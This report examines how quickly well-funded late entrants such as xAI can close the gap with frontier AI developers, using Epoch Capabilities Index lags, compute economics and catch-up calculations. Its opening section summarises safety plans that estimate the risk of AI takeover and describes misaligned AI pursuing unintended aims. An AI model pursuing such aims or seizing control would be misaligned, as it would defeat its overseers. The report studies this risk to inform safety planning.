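# How quickly can late entrants with abundant compute and weak safety practices reach the AI frontier?

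## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Only a handful of companies make them. Some developers began years after the leaders, spent heavily on computing hardware and came close to the best models within a few years. The best-known case is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Outside reviewers have given several of these newcomers low marks for their safety practices, which here means the risk assessments, published policies, outside testing and safeguards that people outside a company can observe. How quickly such a developer can reach the frontier matters because many plans for the safe development of powerful AI depend on careful developers staying ahead.

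### The lead that safety plans rely on

Misalignment is the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts responses to it by how much political will each needs. Plan A needs the most, and assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan C, a single leading company has only its own head start of two to nine months, which it spends on safety. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

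The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out Plan C in more detail. A responsible company leads, and competitors would overtake it within one to twelve months if it stopped. The company keeps building until its systems can automate both AI research and safety research, then pauses and puts them to work on safety. The pause uses up most of the lead and saves the rest for the AI systems that take over the work afterwards, which will also need time to proceed safely. The *Distillation* describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome. *Planning for extreme AI risks* is another playbook for one responsible developer, here named "Magma".

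A well-funded newcomer could erase the lead that a careful company is counting on when it plans a pause. Suppose the company believes it is nine months ahead and intends to pause for six. If a newcomer with abundant compute needs only three months to match it, the company must either keep the pause under three months or let the newcomer pass. If the newcomer passes and has weak safety practices, the world's most capable system will belong to a developer that has done little to prepare for it.

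Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has faced a version of this problem. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic moved away from that commitment in February 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change, earlier versions had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

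Some plans don't rely on any one company's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all AI chips and raise a shared ceiling on capability. The forecasters still consider a late entrant, a secret project run by a cheating government. They assume that the government hides 1.5% of its chips and calculate that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is reassuring only if a shortage of chips holds a developer back.

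### How developers make a frontier model

"Compute" can mean the hardware a developer has or the number of arithmetic operations it uses in training. Each operation is called a FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers use compute at each stage of development.

Developers first collect and clean data, then use it to pre-train a model. They run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. The part of post-training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour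 earned a reward. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so developers can run enormous numbers of attempts without human graders. Since early 2025, a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

A short calculation connects hardware to time. The length of a training run is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved).

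Suppose a hypothetical training run needs 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and working at a quarter of that peak. The run would take two million seconds, or about 23 days, and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Twice as many chips would in principle halve the time, which is the simplest reason to expect abundant hardware to speed up a newcomer.

However, the final training run accounts for only a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and final runs made up 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to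 experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

If AI developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a follower who can learn this from the leaders might avoid much of the expense. We would then expect followers to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu concluded that three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

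Deployment also takes compute, because a model performs calculations, called inference, every time someone uses it. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A newcomer with few customers can therefore do more research than you would expect from its total number of chips. With half of OpenAI's hardware and no users, it could have roughly matched OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

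### Frontier, lag and catch-up time

The frontier is the capability level of the most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier counts only models that developers have released. The research organisation Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

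Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The first two also top the ECI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of high-value work.

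A late entrant is a developer that starts or restarts serious work on frontier models after others have established a lead. Its lag is how long ago the frontier reached the level of its current best model. Its catch-up time is how long it will need to reach the leader's present level. Lag depends on how fast the leader has moved, while catch-up time depends on how fast the late entrant will move.

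The two can differ widely. Suppose a leader's best model scores 160 and its top score rises by 14 points a year, while a follower's best model scores 153. The leader passed 153 six months ago, so the follower's current lag is six months, whatever happens next.

| Follower's pace (points a year) | Time to reach 160 | Lag one year from now | Time to draw level if the leader keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
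| 7 | 12 months | 12 months | Never |
| 14 | 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 21 | 4 months | None | 12 months |

For a gap of G points, the lag is G divided by the leader's past pace, and the catch-up time is G divided by the follower's future pace. The follower can draw level with a moving leader only if it is faster, and the time this takes is G divided by the difference between their paces.

Catch-up time is the measure that matters for planning a pause. If the leader stops at 160, the follower's catch-up time is the longest the leader can pause before losing first place. If a company measured a six-month lag and planned a six-month pause, the fastest follower in the table would catch up two months before the pause ended, and the slowest would catch up six months after the planned end.

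A follower may move faster than the leader did because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage, or because it already knows which methods work. But copying has a minimum delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months, while the rival kept improving.

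The argument in the same essay depends on compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must be ten times as efficient to match the leader. To become more efficient, the follower can invent better methods, replicate the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so the gap stays the same if both adopt the same improvement.

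### Reaching the frontier and staying there

A developer can reach the frontier with one strong release and fall behind again within a few months. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored 146.9 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.5 for the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-pro, a difference well within the margin of error. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. In August 2026 xAI's best model, Grok 4.6, scored 156.2, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The frontier had passed Grok 4.6's score in February, so xAI was about six months behind. By the same method, it was twelve weeks behind when it released Grok 4.

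Staying at the frontier takes a steady supply of better models. Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every seven or eight weeks. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. A late entrant with weak safety practices can upset a safety plan without setting a record. If it matches the leader even once, when the leader wants to pause, the leader has no margin left. The leader regains some of that margin only if the entrant later falls behind, for example by six months.

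### Three claims about compute and safety

People discussing late entrants often conflate the claims that compute is necessary to reach the frontier, that it is sufficient, and that weak safety practices help entrants get there faster. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

If compute is necessary, no developer can reach the frontier without hardware on roughly the leaders' scale. A single developer that did so with a tenth of their compute would be a counterexample. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close in January 2025, when its R1 model scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, released the month before. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculated that o1 took ten times as many. But R1 still fell short of o1, and the comparison leaves out the compute each company used for experiments. Epoch AI judges that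 compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage, though it describes its evidence as limited.

If compute alone is sufficient, any developer with as much hardware as the leaders will reach the frontier. Developers that have the hardware but stay behind are therefore the informative cases, and a study that looks only at successful newcomers will miss them. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta's frontier laboratory used the equivalent of about 1.0 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. By August 2026, Meta's best model was about seven points behind Anthropic's on the ECI, or half a year of frontier progress. This gap suggests that something besides hardware matters. But the compute estimates are loose. If Meta's figure is at the low end of its range and Anthropic's is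 at the high end, Meta's laboratory had only about a third of Anthropic's compute. A company rich enough to buy chips can also hire experienced researchers, so a study of spending has to separate what went to chips from what went to researchers.

The claim about safety practices is the hardest to test. Even if a newcomer is both fast and careless, carelessness may not be what made it fast. It may have few published policies because it is young. Being behind may also have led it to do less safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Better evidence would be the time and compute that careful developers spend on safety work, comparisons between developers with similar hardware and different practices, or a change in one developer's speed after it tightened or loosened its safety rules.

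How much a developer gains from weak safety practices also depends on which safety work it cuts. If the follower in the invented example skips a month of testing before each release, its models come out a month sooner and its lag falls from six months to five. The gain stays at one month because the follower improves no faster than before. If it instead moves researchers and chips from safety work to making models more capable, it may improve faster, and its advantage would then grow each month.

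## Measurements of the gap between leaders and followers

Nobody can observe a follower's catch-up time in advance, so researchers mostly measure lag and use past lags as a guide. They need a scale that can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, and a rule for converting a difference on that scale into months. Both choices greatly affect the result, and published averages for much the same followers range from three to seven months.

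### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly, and older models score close to zero on a benchmark hard enough to do so. Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index, which covered 168 models by July 2026.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

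score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score about 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Between capabilities of 170 and 180, the expected score rises by less than two percentage points, so the benchmark is almost useless for telling which of two models in that range is better.

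A statistical program estimates these numbers together, choosing the values that best predict the scores models got. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because any model that took two tests links those two tests on the scale. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. It fixed the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

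Epoch AI compared the points with the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead of another could handle tasks about three times as long.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores change. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in the July 2026 data, but Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7 in the September data. Differences of a point or less mean very little, though they can determine which model counts as the leader.

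### Turning points into months

One way to convert a gap in points to months is to divide it by the frontier's annual rate of improvement, but that rate has changed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap equals fourteen months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

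The other way to measure the gap is to look up the date when a frontier model first passed the follower's score. This requires no assumption about the pace of progress, but the result depends on when companies happened to release their models.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.0. The best model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6, so the gap equalled six and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Measured by release dates, the gap was five months, because the frontier had passed 151.0 with Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. This increased the gap measured by points to nine months, while the gap by release dates was still five.

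### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI measured how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones, using data up to December 2025. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model and calculated how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

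Epoch AI found smaller lags for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025 it estimated that they had trailed the most capable models by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months and 8 points so far that year, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

Those last two numbers seem to conflict, because a gap of eight points at 14 points a year is a lag of about seven months, not four. Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counted as catching up. To see how much the results depended on which benchmark scores it had, it resampled the scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model counted as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits, so Epoch AI treated it as having caught up unless it was fairly sure that it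 had not. When Epoch AI instead required the follower's central score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month arises because the division assumes steady progress, while the frontier moves in jumps.

Six months is therefore the better estimate of the typical lag, while a leader could be confident of a lag of roughly four months. The tie rules also help explain why Chinese models seem to trail by more than open-weight ones, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The studies also covered different periods, and the open-weight group includes American models such as Meta's Llama series.

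Neither group is a good stand-in for a newcomer with abundant compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These lags mostly describe developers with less hardware than the leaders, so a newcomer with as many chips as the leaders might lag less.

Epoch AI has not repeated the general comparison since May 2026, but it has measured narrower skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity version of the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

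The frontier has sped up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 11.5 points above the record from June. This is a rate of more than 27 points a year, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. At that rate, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of only three and a half months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leader has accelerated, even if the follower is no closer in capability.

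### How long leads last

GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader from then to the end of June 2026, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at 98 days. Epoch AI counted any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and some of those increases were well within the margin of error.

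Seven weeks is how long a model stays on top, and a company can stay there much longer by replacing its own models. On the September 2026 scores, four OpenAI models in a row held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025, about seven months. The same scores make it possible to calculate, after the fact, how long other developers took to match each record:

| Model that set the record | Released | Months until another developer matched it | Months until a developer other than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic matched it |
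|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11.6 (Anthropic) | 16.3 (Meta) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3.2 (Google) | 6.7 (xAI) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7.1 (Google) | 9.4 (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.4 (Google) | 6.4 (xAI) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 4.1 (Anthropic) | 7.1 (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 1.5 (Anthropic) | More than 4; still unmatched on 1 September |

Since the end of 2024, developers outside the leading three have usually needed six to nine months to match a new record, about twice as long as the leaders' closest rivals. The exact figures are sensitive to small differences in score. For example, xAI's Grok 4 missed o3's score by less than 0.2 points in July 2025, and counting that as a match would cut both figures for o3 to under three months. These followers also already had models in development when each record was set, so the table does not show how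 long a company starting from nothing would take.

Forecasts of catch-up time are rarer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) extended the trend in Chinese models' scores to estimate when they would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The central estimate was March 2027, a catch-up time of eleven months, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The analyst also used trend lines to estimate the current lag at about six months. The catch-up time is longer than the lag because the Chinese trend was rising more slowly than the American one.

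### Lags of individual developers

The same index gives a lag for each developer, measured against a straight line through the frontier's scores since April 2024, when progress accelerated by about 90% according to Epoch AI. The line rises by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. A developer's lag on a given day is the time since the line reached the score of its best model so far. The lag is negative if that score is above the line, which means the developer is ahead of the trend.

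The first two columns of figures give the smallest and largest lags by this method up to February 2026. The last column uses Epoch AI's September scores and actual release dates, so it is only roughly comparable.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Lag on 1 September 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 5.9 |
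| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 6.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) | 6.8 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) | 5.9 |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) | 20.5 |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 6.8 |

Anthropic's smallest and largest lags fall in the same month, and so do Google's. A developer's lag grows by a month every month between releases, regardless of its internal progress, and then drops when it releases a stronger model. Meta is the extreme case. It released no stronger model for a year after Llama 4, and when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, its lag, measured by release dates, fell from nearly nineteen months to under five. An estimate based on Meta's lag in March would have badly understated its capabilities.

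Even the release date can be unclear. Epoch AI lists 17 February 2025 as the publication date of xAI's Grok 3 but 9 April as the release date of the version it tested. With the earlier date, one of xAI's longest lags would have ended seven weeks sooner.

Google's figure has also changed since September. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, tying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and bringing Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

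### Does the choice of tests make followers look closer?

The measured gap can differ by a factor of three or more depending on the index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The ECI range was based on a provisional score of 155.5, but it still holds for Epoch AI's later score of 157.3, which falls between the same two American models. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test by hand, and at the time agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its index. Kimi K3 was strong at coding but weaker on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems.

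Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which raises their scores by more than their general ability. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, and warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too small.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best model that people could already download trailed the leader by 26 points. The 12-point gap is the relevant one for judging a follower's ability to build models, because that ability doesn't depend on whether the developer has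 published the weights.

The change from 3 to 12 is not a reliable measure of how much tuning had inflated the followers' scores, because Artificial Analysis changed much else at the same time. It added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. It also dropped 30 physics questions that seven frontier models had answered correctly on every attempt. Harder tests can spread out models' scores even if nobody tuned for the old ones.

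Scores for single models run at different levels of effort give a rough idea of how much the scale stretched. The difference between low and maximum effort doubled from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and rose from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Tuning is unlikely to explain these increases, because each comparison involves one model with one training history. If the whole scale had stretched by the same proportions, the 3-point gap would have grown to between 4 and 6 points, leaving at least half of the 12 points to other causes. Tuning is a plausible cause, but so is the new subject matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on the new test of scientific research tasks, against 63% for the best model, yet it ranked first on another test of work in a computer terminal.

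How testers run a model also affects its score. The newsletter Interconnects notes that both Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, give models a simple command line and a fixed limit on text for coding tasks. Developers train their models to work inside richer software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so these tests may misjudge what each model can do in practice. It isn't clear whether this lowers leaders' or followers' scores more.

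Any method that looks for the first model to cross a threshold is also biased towards leaders. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model across will often have had a lucky result. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at such a result, and the gap looks longer than it is. The catch-up times for record-setting models above have the same weakness, since an accidentally high score is more likely to set a record. Tuning by followers makes the gap look shorter, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

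### Models that developers keep unreleased

All these figures describe the public frontier. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

Claude Mythos Preview suggests how far a company's internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and in April the company gave limited access to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The best public model in late February scored 156.2, and no public model reached 161 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was as strong as the one Anthropic later announced, the company was about 5 points and two months ahead of the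 best public model.

A hidden model like this affects lag and catch-up time differently. The public frontier passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March 2026. Counting Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic's staff got access would make that date only nine days earlier, so Kimi K3's lag would hardly change. But anyone who estimated in March how long a follower needed to reach the leader would have used a score for the leader that was several points too low.

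Gaps measured from public releases probably understate the leaders' real advantage, because safety testing delays their releases. scaling01 suggests that American developers' more thorough testing before release could add another month to their lead over Chinese developers. A careful leader may therefore be well ahead of its public score, while a careless newcomer's score is close to its real position because it releases each model as soon as training finishes.

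However, followers can also hold back models, which the leader cannot see. A company deciding whether its lead is large enough for it to pause knows its own best model but only its rivals' released ones. If it compares these directly, it will overestimate its lead whenever a rival is developing a model stronger than those it has released.

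## xAI: from founding to the frontier in three years

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two years later its Grok 4 model was roughly level with the best in the world. The company then fell behind, even though it was building one of the largest AI computing sites anywhere. In August 2026, by then a division of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, it came close to the leaders again, but by December it was well behind.

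xAI is probably the best single test of what compute can do for a newcomer, because it put so much hardware to work so soon. It is also an unusual case. Musk could supply it with money, chips and engineers from his other companies.

### From 15,000 chips to Grok 4

xAI trained Grok-2 on only about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Hetzner's *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (2024), and released a test version in August 2024. At the start of September it switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. No other single AI cluster had as many. Musk said the work took 122 days from start to finish. xAI had raised $6 billion that May, and it got a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

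The new cluster let xAI train models with far more compute. If an H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at a quarter of that, 15,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, and 100,000 would perform about 2 × 10²⁶. xAI kept adding hardware, and Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than a hundred times its estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and fell short of OpenAI's two-month-old o1 on Epoch AI's scores. Grok 4 followed in July. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its index, and on Epoch's ECI the model was within a point of the leader. According to TBPN Digest (2025), xAI had split Grok 4's training compute equally between pre-training and post-training. OpenAI's reasoning models had already shown how much reinforcement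 learning could add, so xAI was devoting a large amount of compute to a method that others had proved.

It had taken xAI 24 months to get from its founding to the frontier, and ten months from switching on Colossus.

### A bigger site and a longer lag

xAI started on a second site before it had finished Grok 4. It bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted enough cooling equipment there for about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. They calculated that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen. Part of the speed came from how xAI got its electricity. Gas turbines had met resistance in Memphis, so the company put them across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to twelve months without a permit.

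Meanwhile, the first Colossus had grown to about 230,000 chips. Ontiveros and colleagues expected Colossus 2 to be training large models by early 2026, and they thought xAI's approach to reinforcement learning might let it overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

xAI fell behind after Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and xAI did not match it on the ECI until February 2026. By then the best public model was about six points above GPT-5. Artificial Analysis reported in *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) that Grok 4.3, released on 30 April, scored 53 on its index. That was about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of roughly three months. In early June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Grok 4.3 in twelfth place, eight points behind Claude Opus 4.8. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi all scored higher than Grok 4.3,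 even though MiniMax is far smaller than xAI and has a fraction of its hardware.

### Why the hardware did not prevent the slide

xAI struggled to use all its chips as one machine. In a large training run, chips must constantly exchange results, so a slow link or a slower type of chip holds up the rest. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the first Colossus to its other data centres. It rented that site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic may have been able to use it for work that separate groups of chips can do, such as answering customers' questions.

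The rental cannot explain Grok's slide, because Grok was already behind when the deal became public in May. Customers probably were not using up the chips either. Osmonbekov reported in *Top analyst* (2026) that Grok's adoption trailed its competitors' by a wide margin. Some observers took the rental as a sign that Musk was losing interest. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) raised doubts about Grok's future and quoted the investor Cathie Wood's prediction that SpaceX would turn heavy losses at Colossus into profits by renting out computing capacity.

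The models xAI released also got smaller. By Musk's figures, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had base models of about 3 trillion parameters. The base model behind Grok on X in May 2026 had 0.5 trillion. A small model is cheap to run, but an odd product for a company with so many chips. xAI was probably using much of its hardware for models that nobody outside the company has seen. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Compute used on a model adds nothing to a developer's measured capability until the model is finished. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. It had not done so by 7 December.

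Staffing is harder to assess. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* described strong researchers but high turnover, which it linked to twelve-hour days and seven-day weeks. In September 2025, xAI laid off 500 of the people who labelled its training data. It reorganised in February 2026 as co-founders left, and SatNews (2026) reported that the restructured teams' immediate priorities were a payments product and putting Grok into SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Neither project would have helped much with a frontier model. Denain and Wu found that most research compute goes to experiments, so losing the people who choose those experiments makes the same chips less productive.

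Software may have been a problem too. Musk disclosed in December 2026 that a team including former Starship engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run Grok. xAI probably would not have done this if the old programs had been making full use of its chips.

xAI had abundant compute compared with most companies, but The Decoder noted that even with Colossus 2, it would have far less in total than OpenAI. The leaders were also buying chips, so xAI had to grow quickly just to keep its place.

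These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. I put the most weight on the small size of the released models and the delays to the large ones, because Musk himself supplied the figures.

### SpaceX, Cursor and three models in eleven weeks

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion and, according to *xAI Blasts Off*, made more funding possible for xAI's research. xAI needed the money, having lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion the year before, according to McIntyre's *Grok Was Always Going To Cripple SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and shortly afterwards exercised an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding assistant, for $60 billion (Constellation Research, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, 2026). The xAI division has been called SpaceXAI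 since July.

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. SpaceX built it on V9, a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, then trained it further on data from Cursor, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). It scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three, came out in late April, so Grok 4.5 was about eleven weeks behind. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also passed it by 16 July.

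Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August with a score of 61. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). Forkast pointed out that SpaceX released Grok 4.6 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's testing and limits.

On the August scale, Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 scored 56 and Grok 4.6 scored 61, so Grok 4.6 gained 5 points over Grok 4.5. Comparing scores across the two articles would overstate that gain as 7 points, because Grok 4.5 had scored 54 in the earlier one. Fable 5's score also rose between the articles, from 60 to 62.

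A change in Artificial Analysis's tests in June makes Grok 4.5's comeback look steeper than it was. Under the new tests, Grok 4.3's score fell from 53 to 38, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 61 to 56. The gap between them grew from 8 points to 18 although neither model had changed, so part of the deficit that Grok 4.5 later recovered from was due to the new tests.

SpaceX released Grok 4.7, with another new base model, on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in the company's own tests, Grok 4.7 comfortably beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

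| Model | Released | Scale | Standing | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | About 15,000 H100s | High on some chatbot leaderboards | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 3 trillion parameters | Below OpenAI's o1 on the ECI | At least 2 months (ECI) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP; about 3 trillion parameters | First on the Artificial Analysis index | 12 weeks (ECI) |
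| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | About 0.5 trillion parameters | Twelfth by early June | 3 months (Artificial Analysis) |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion parameters | Fourth | 11 weeks (Artificial Analysis) |
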